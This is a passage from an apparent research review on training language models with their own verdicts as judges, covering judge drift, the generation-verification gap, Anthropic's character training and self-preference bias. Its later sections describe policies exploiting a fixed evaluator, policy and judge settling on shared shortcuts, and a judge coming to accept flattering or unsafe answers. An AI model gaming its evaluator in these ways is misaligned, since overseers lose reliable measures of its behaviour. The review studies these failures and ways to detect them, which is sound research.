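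Zhou and colleagues then trained the model to make its verdicts as a judge agree with the policy's implicit reward, and used a pair for DPO only when they did. They also averaged the judge's verdicts over four prompts and penalised length. The corrected win rate rose to 24.9 per cent, above the 15.9 per cent they got with a separate, specialised reward model. So agreement between two weak signals was a useful filter, as it had been for Li and colleagues. But a pair passes the filter only if the implicit reward already favours the answer the judge prefers, so if the judge disagreed with the policy about a whole class of answers, these pairs could not change the policy's preferences on those answers.

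### Learning to judge and learning to answer

A model generates and judges with the same weights, so training it to do one can change how it does the other, even if its verdicts are never used as rewards. Chen and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving the problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. In both cases, a program checked the solutions against known answers, so the standard of correctness came from outside the model.

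| Model size | Problems solved after training to solve | Problems solved after training to judge | Judging accuracy before training | Judging accuracy after training to solve | Judging accuracy after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

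Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote shorter solutions, with the largest using about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models being better at checking their work only when something looks wrong. In a separate test, they planted errors in partly finished solutions, and the model trained to judge recovered from them more often.

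Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model correspondingly better at judging solutions. The smallest model fits this conclusion, and it did not get better at judging its own solutions either. The 3-billion-parameter model got worse at judging, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. The accuracy figures in the table come from judging another model's solutions, so they may not carry over exactly to self-judging.

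In Yuan and colleagues' study, adding the grading examples had no visible effect on the answers. When the two models were compared, the one trained with the examples won 30.5 per cent of the time and the one trained without them won 30.9 per cent, with the rest ties. One possible reason is that their model was trained to imitate 1,630 finished gradings, whereas Chen and colleagues' models were trained to judge for a thousand steps, with a reward for each correct verdict. The transfer from judging to answering may also be easier in mathematics, because finding an error in a solution is part of solving the problem.

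If the same transfer occurs with values, training a model to judge conduct differently could also change how it behaves, even if it is never trained on its own verdicts. An experiment on self-rewarding training would then have to separate the effect of using the model's verdicts to choose between answers from the effect of any training the model has had as a judge.

### Self-judging and Claude's character

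The studies so far measured helpfulness, accuracy and agreement with human raters, but Anthropic has also used self-judging to train something closer to values. Willison (2024) quotes the company's description of this "character training". Claude writes messages a person might send that relate to a particular trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. It is then shown the trait, writes several replies that fit it, and ranks them by how well they fit. Anthropic uses these rankings to train a preference model, which scores answers, and uses that model to teach Claude the trait.

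In Anthropic's character training, Claude does the writing and the ranking, but people choose the traits, which both the generator and the judge receive. An Anthropic researcher quoted in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* likes the method because it resembles Claude "training in its own character", without human data. But Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just published research on how to give AI a personality* quotes the company as saying that constructing and adjusting the traits is "relatively hands-on" work for its researchers.

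The trait about AI sentience shows how much this choice matters. Anthropic says it had previously trained models to say they were not sentient, or to avoid the subject. For Claude's character, it instead wrote a trait describing the question as hard to settle and dependent on uncertain matters of philosophy and fact. Claude could have ranked its own replies consistently and skilfully under either policy, but it would have favoured denial under the first and open-mindedness under the second, because Anthropic wrote a different trait.

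When a trait is broad, the judge may still have to choose between replies that fit it equally well. For example, two replies can both treat the question of sentience as open, one with curiosity and the other with caution. If Claude always preferred the curious reply, even under differently worded traits, its rankings would add a preference that Anthropic had not written down. Checking for this would require the rankings, or at least a measure of how stable they were.

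Anthropic has disclosed much less than that. *Character training induces motivation clarification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that outsiders do not know the exact details of the process, past or present. Anthropic said its researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour, but its account gives no figures for these changes and does not compare Claude with a copy that learned the same traits without ranking its own replies.

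Such a comparison is possible because character training can work without self-judging. In a version described by Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, another model, GLM-4.5-Air, is given a description of the desired character and writes replies in that style. DPO treats these as the winning answers and replies written without the description as the losing ones, so no ranking is needed. If this produced the same character as self-ranking from the same description, Claude's verdicts would have contributed little beyond the work of ranking replies.

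More recent work from Anthropic did find changes in behaviour on its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. Training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. The best results came from teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or from training it on richer descriptions of its character. Documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, and stories about AIs behaving admirably also helped, even though neither resembled the tests.

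Explaining why one action is better than another is similar to judging, so this may be the closest parallel outside mathematics to Chen and colleagues' result. But Anthropic was teaching principles it had chosen. Better results on its evaluations show that Claude's behaviour moved towards those principles, but we can't tell from them whether Claude would have ranked the actions the same way before the training.

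## Checking what the training passed on and whether the judge changed

To find out whether training changed how a model ranks actions, a developer needs a copy from before the training. The judge and the generator share weights, so training the generator may well have changed the ranking too.

This makes apparent success hard to interpret. Suppose a model flatters its users but rates flattery poorly when it judges. After training on its own verdicts, it rates nearly everything it writes highly. It may have stopped flattering, or it may still flatter but no longer rate flattery poorly. The gap closes either way, but the judge's standard shaped the policy only in the first case.

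### Scoring the old and the new answers

A developer can tell these cases apart by keeping a frozen copy of the old judge and some of the old answers. The frozen judge, the updated judge, and an oracle such as a panel of people then score both the old and the new answers. The frozen judge's scores show whether the answers moved towards the original standard. If the updated judge scores the old answers differently from the frozen judge, the judge has changed. The oracle's scores show whether the answers improved.

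The updated judge will usually prefer the new answers, since the training rewarded answers that the judge liked. That leaves four main patterns:

| Frozen judge prefers the new answers | Oracle prefers the new answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The answers moved towards the original standard and improved |
| Yes | No | The answers moved towards the original verdicts, but those verdicts were mistaken or easy to fool |
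| No | Yes | The answers improved by a standard that the original judge did not apply |
| No | No | The judge came to accept what the generator does |

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two models each reply to 100 users who want an opinion on a business plan, and the table gives the number of replies that each rater accepts as candid:

| | Frozen judge | Updated judge | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
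| Model A, old replies | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| Model A, new replies | 80 | 85 | 78 |
| Model B, old replies | 40 | 65 | 45 |
| Model B, new replies | 38 | 85 | 36 |

If the developer always used the current judge, approval would rise from 40 to 85 for both models. But only model A became more candid. Its frozen judge accepts twice as many of the new replies as of the old ones, and its updated judge rates the old replies almost as the frozen judge did. Model B's frozen judge rates the new replies no better than the old ones, while its updated judge accepts 25 more of the old replies than the frozen judge did. Model B's judge may have become more lenient toward every reply, or it may now rank flattering replies above candid ones. Asking both judges to compare replies in pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

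The frozen judge matters more than the oracle for deciding whether the model's own judgment influenced the training, because a model could move its policy towards a standard of its own that most people would reject. But the frozen judge may also approve of new answers for bad reasons, because training can produce kinds of answers it has never assessed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit a fixed evaluator in this way. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an evaluator improved more when it trained on the current policy's answers, and could get worse when it kept training on old ones.

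These are good reasons to update the judge used in training, but a developer still needs a frozen judge for comparison. The same survey warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without any outside check can settle on shared shortcuts.

### How a changing judge makes mistakes worse

The clearest evidence on joint change comes from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They measured "self-reward fidelity", which is how closely a model's verdicts on its own current answers agree with an oracle's:

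fidelity = average of 1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|.

Here y is the model's answer to question x, o is the oracle's score and r is the model's own score, both between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two scores agree. GPT-5 was the oracle. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to respond safely to requests, some of which were harmful, and answer quality was the share of responses that the oracle rated safe.

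At the start, 89.9 per cent of the model's responses were safe, and its verdicts agreed with the oracle 84.8 per cent of the time. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts raised the share of safe responses to 92.2 per cent, or to 95.6 per cent when the researchers removed errors from the labels. When they instead reversed 15 per cent of the correct labels, initial agreement with the oracle dropped to 72.1 per cent, and the share of safe responses fell by 13.3 points over the three rounds.

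Bad labels would harm any training, so Zhu and colleagues compared two copies of the model that shared the same first round, including the same reversed labels. After that, one copy's judge kept changing with the policy, while the other copy's verdicts came from a frozen copy of the original judge. Both policies continued to train on fresh answers, with no further labels reversed.

| Initial agreement with the oracle | Change in quality over all three rounds, changing judge | Change after the first round, changing judge | Change after the first round, frozen judge |
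|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Agreement was 72.1 per cent after the corrupted round, only about half a point lower than before. Nearly all of the decline came in later rounds, and only in the copy whose judge could change. The first round had apparently altered that judge, which then mislabelled answers in the next rounds.

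A simple approximation shows how wrong labels can make the judge worse. Let g and h be the gradients of the answering loss and the judging loss. A training step on answering changes the weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size, so it changes the judging loss by roughly −η(g · h). If g and h point in broadly the same direction, g · h is positive and the step improves both roles. If wrong labels turn g far enough away from h, g · h becomes negative and the judge gets worse. This argument covers only a single small step, and Zhu and colleagues did not prove that repeated steps must end in collapse.

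With the model's own uncorrupted labels, freezing the judge made little difference. Answer quality reached about 91.5 per cent with the frozen judge and 92.2 per cent with the changing one, in a single run each. Both judges started at 84.8 per cent agreement with the oracle, and the changing judge's agreement rose to 91.1 per cent.

That rise could mean that the judge became more accurate or that it came to approve almost every response. A judge that labels every response safe agrees with the oracle whenever the response is safe, so its fidelity equals the answer quality. Such a judge would have scored 89.9 per cent before training, which is better than the real judge did, and 92.2 per cent afterwards. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know separately how often the real judge accepts safe responses and how often it accepts unsafe ones.

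In one case, the published figures are enough to show that the judge had failed. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, got worse even when it trained on its own unaltered verdicts. Its answer quality fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent and its fidelity from 71.8 to 44.4 per cent. If p is the share of safe responses, and the judge accepts a share t of the safe ones and u of the unsafe ones, then

fidelity = pt + (1 − p)(1 − u).

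Since p = 0.454 and fidelity is 0.444, t must be smaller than u, whatever their exact values. So by the end, the judge accepted unsafe responses at least as readily as safe ones.

Another test suggests that changes in the judge caused much of this decline. Zhu and colleagues took 16 sample answers, worked out which changes to the weights would alter the verdicts on them, and removed half of that part of each update. The same small model then finished with an answer quality of 84.4 per cent instead of 45.4. In Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary training, about 45 per cent of what this method removed would have moved the judge closer to the oracle, and about 40 per cent would have moved it further away. So even when self-rewarding training goes well, it seems to push the judge both towards the oracle and away from it.

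The results were better on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Qwen-3-4B's answer quality rose from 62.4 to 69.6 per cent and its fidelity from 89.4 to 91.0 per cent. A judge that accepted every answer would have had a fidelity of only 62.4 per cent before training and 69.6 per cent after, so this judge could tell right answers from wrong ones both times. However, changing the training prompts could lower answer quality even in otherwise stable models.

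Developers can monitor fidelity with few labelled answers. Estimates for Llama-3.1-8B based on just 32 had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points. But no level of fidelity is safe for every model and task, and fidelity does not show whether the policy adopted the judge's original standard. Testing that would require the frozen judge to rate the answers of the copy whose judge changed. This study instead used the frozen judge to train a second copy.

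### Why a vanished gap proves little

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds of self-training on school mathematics problems with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The generation–verification gap, the gain from filtering a model's answers by its own verdicts, fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in all four models. When the 7B model used the probability of the word "Correct" as its verdict, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

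The gap can be zero even if the generator hasn't learned all it could from the judge. On a single question, the gap is p(1 − p)(t − u) / (pt + (1 − p)u), where p is here the chance that the model answers correctly, and t and u are the chances that the judge accepts a right answer and a wrong one. The gap is zero if the model always answers correctly (p = 1), and also if it always answers incorrectly (p = 0), since the judge then has no right answer to choose. It is also zero if the judge accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones (t = u), as it would if its standard had fallen.

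The gap closes even if the judge only echoes the generator. In the earlier example, repeated sharpening raised the leading answer's probability p from 60 to 96 per cent in three rounds without using any separate standard. Whether that answer is right or wrong, p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to about 0.04, which leaves little for any judge to add, however good it is.

Song and colleagues found signs of this narrowing when they measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. To see how both can happen, suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering one question correctly and a 5 per cent chance on another. Training raises the first to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average accuracy of a single answer rises from 17.5 to 45 per cent. But before training, with 32 tries at each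 question, the model would get the first right almost always and the second 81 per cent of the time, for an average of about 90 per cent. After training, it never gets the second right, so the average falls to 50 per cent.

Song and colleagues suggest that the judge may fail to recognise rare right answers, so that training removes them. This would matter for values too. If a model is candid in one reply out of fifty and training removes those replies, a judge that favours candour will later have no candid replies to reward.

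The verdicts did not produce all of the gains in accuracy either. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models did better than expected from filtering their answers, because they had learned to write answers in the format the test required.

A better test would have the updated judge evaluate the old answers, which still include both right and wrong attempts at the same question. If it can still tell them apart, the judge has kept its ability and the gap closed because the policy changed. If it cannot, the judge has got worse.

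### A theory of why the gains level off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, treat the gap as the force that drives self-improvement. The "solver" is the generator. For the "verifier", the model writes several answers, drops those it scores too low, and picks the remaining one with the highest probability per token. Let S be the solver's uncertainty, the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer, and V the same quantity for the picked answer. Their equations are, in slightly simplified notation,

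dS/dt = −α(kG − b) and dV/dt = −β(kG − b), where G = S − V.

The constant α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier. The gap G shrinks exponentially towards b/k, which is not necessarily zero.

Suppose S starts at 10 and V at 6, with α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and k = b = 1. The gap G is 4, so kG − b is 3. In the first round, S falls by 1.5 to 8.5 and V falls by 0.6 to 5.4. In the second round, kG − b is 2.1, so both fall by less. If this continues, S approaches 5 and V approaches 4, so training stops helping as the gap approaches 1.

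The curves fit well, explaining more than 90 per cent of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds with Phi-4-mini, a small model. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems also rose, from 30.3 to 45.1 per cent on competition mathematics and from 73.4 to 88.5 per cent on school mathematics. But many processes level off in roughly this way, so a good fit is weak evidence that the gap caused the improvement. Sun and colleagues call their mathematical model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the pattern without deriving it from how the network learns.

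The theory also does little to show whether the judge applies a separate standard. The model's scores remove some candidates, but the policy's own probabilities determine the final choice, so part of what the theory calls verification repeats the policy's existing preferences. Low uncertainty also does not imply accuracy, as Fu and colleagues' theory of self-rewarding training showed. Because the equations allow both roles only to improve or stay the same, they cannot represent the deterioration that Zhu and colleagues observed.

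In the theory, outside help can raise the limit by improving the verifier. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the picked answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On competition mathematics, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 3.4. On school mathematics, where the models already did well, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.8. Results were similar whether the outside answers came early or late in training.

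### Own verdicts against correct labels

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (June 2026), Qi, Baby and colleagues measured how much worse a model performs after training on its own verdicts instead of correct labels. They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out from people's statements who is which. The model judged each of its answers several times, and the researchers used an answer for training only if enough of the verdicts agreed.

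Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, trained on puzzles with two or three people and then faced puzzles with up to eight:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds on its own verdicts | 43.3% |
| Three rounds on its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| One round on correct labels | 46.6% |
| One round on its own verdicts, then one on correct labels | 53.2% |

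One round of training on correct labels therefore did better than three rounds on the model's own verdicts. Even the small gain in the third round is doubtful, because Qi and colleagues tried four levels of required agreement between verdicts and the table shows only the best result. The other three levels left accuracy lower than it had been after two rounds.

Both kinds of label apply the same standard, because each puzzle has one correct solution. The difference between them therefore measures the judge's mistakes, but not whether the judge values anything the generator ignores. Training on the model's own verdicts made single answers more accurate but left accuracy over 32 attempts largely unchanged. Qi and colleagues interpret this as sharpening solutions the model could already find.

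The larger Gemma 3 12B came much closer to the oracle when it could also revise its work. When the judge rejected an answer, the generator tried again, and if the judge accepted the new answer, the two became a training pair. Accuracy rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for one round on correct labels. The comparison somewhat favours self-judging, because the run with correct labels did not include revisions. Revision can still help in a way that ranking alone cannot, because it gives the judge new candidates. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where Qi and colleagues used only the simpler method, the gains were small. Gemma 3 4B rose from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent on one of them.

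### When the judge prefers its own answers

A judge can also give high marks to whatever sounds like its own work, which researchers call self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with a trusted outside judge's scores for the same answers, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

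This correction is not enough if the judge is also bad at the task. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and might vote for its own wrong answer for that reason alone. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement.

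The control made a large difference. On a test of following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6 per cent probability of being the better one, and other models' inferior answers 32.7 per cent. Only the difference, 4.9 points, is evidence of favouritism. Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that uncertainty about the task accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some favouritism remained, especially in larger models. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, though on only 58 questions.

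*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about equally. Each judge's bias score is how often it picked its own answer whichever answer came first, minus how often it picked a given answer when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229 (0.193 − 0.422). Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

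A positive score could mean that the model recognises its own work, but a judge and a generator with the same taste would also produce one, since the generator would write in the style that the judge likes best. Shared taste would be evidence against a separate standard. Claude's negative score suggests that the judge likes a style that the generator does not usually produce. But GPT-5 and Gemini may have overrated Claude's answers, in which case the pairs were not equal. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges from November, guards against a similar problem by comparing each judge with human raters and then subtracting the same difference for six unrelated judges. Most of the judges it tested still favoured answers from their own model or model family.

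Familiarity explains only part of self-preference. If a judge only rewarded text it found probable, its self-preference should disappear when the answers are about equally predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on the most predictable quarter of answers, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was only 1.03 for health questions but still 1.48 for programming. When judges correctly identified a program as their own, it was 1.88.

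In self-rewarding training, every candidate is the model's own answer, so a general preference for its own work would not help the judge choose between them. If the preference adds the same bonus to every score, the reweighting rule cancels it out. The danger is a bonus that is larger for the model's most typical answers, because training would then make those answers more common in every round, much as a pure echo does.

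Self-preference also affects the comparison of old and new answers. The updated judge generated the new answers, so it may prefer them even if they are no better. The frozen judge has the opposite bias, because its weights generated the old answers. If it still prefers the new answers, it does so despite any bias towards the old ones.
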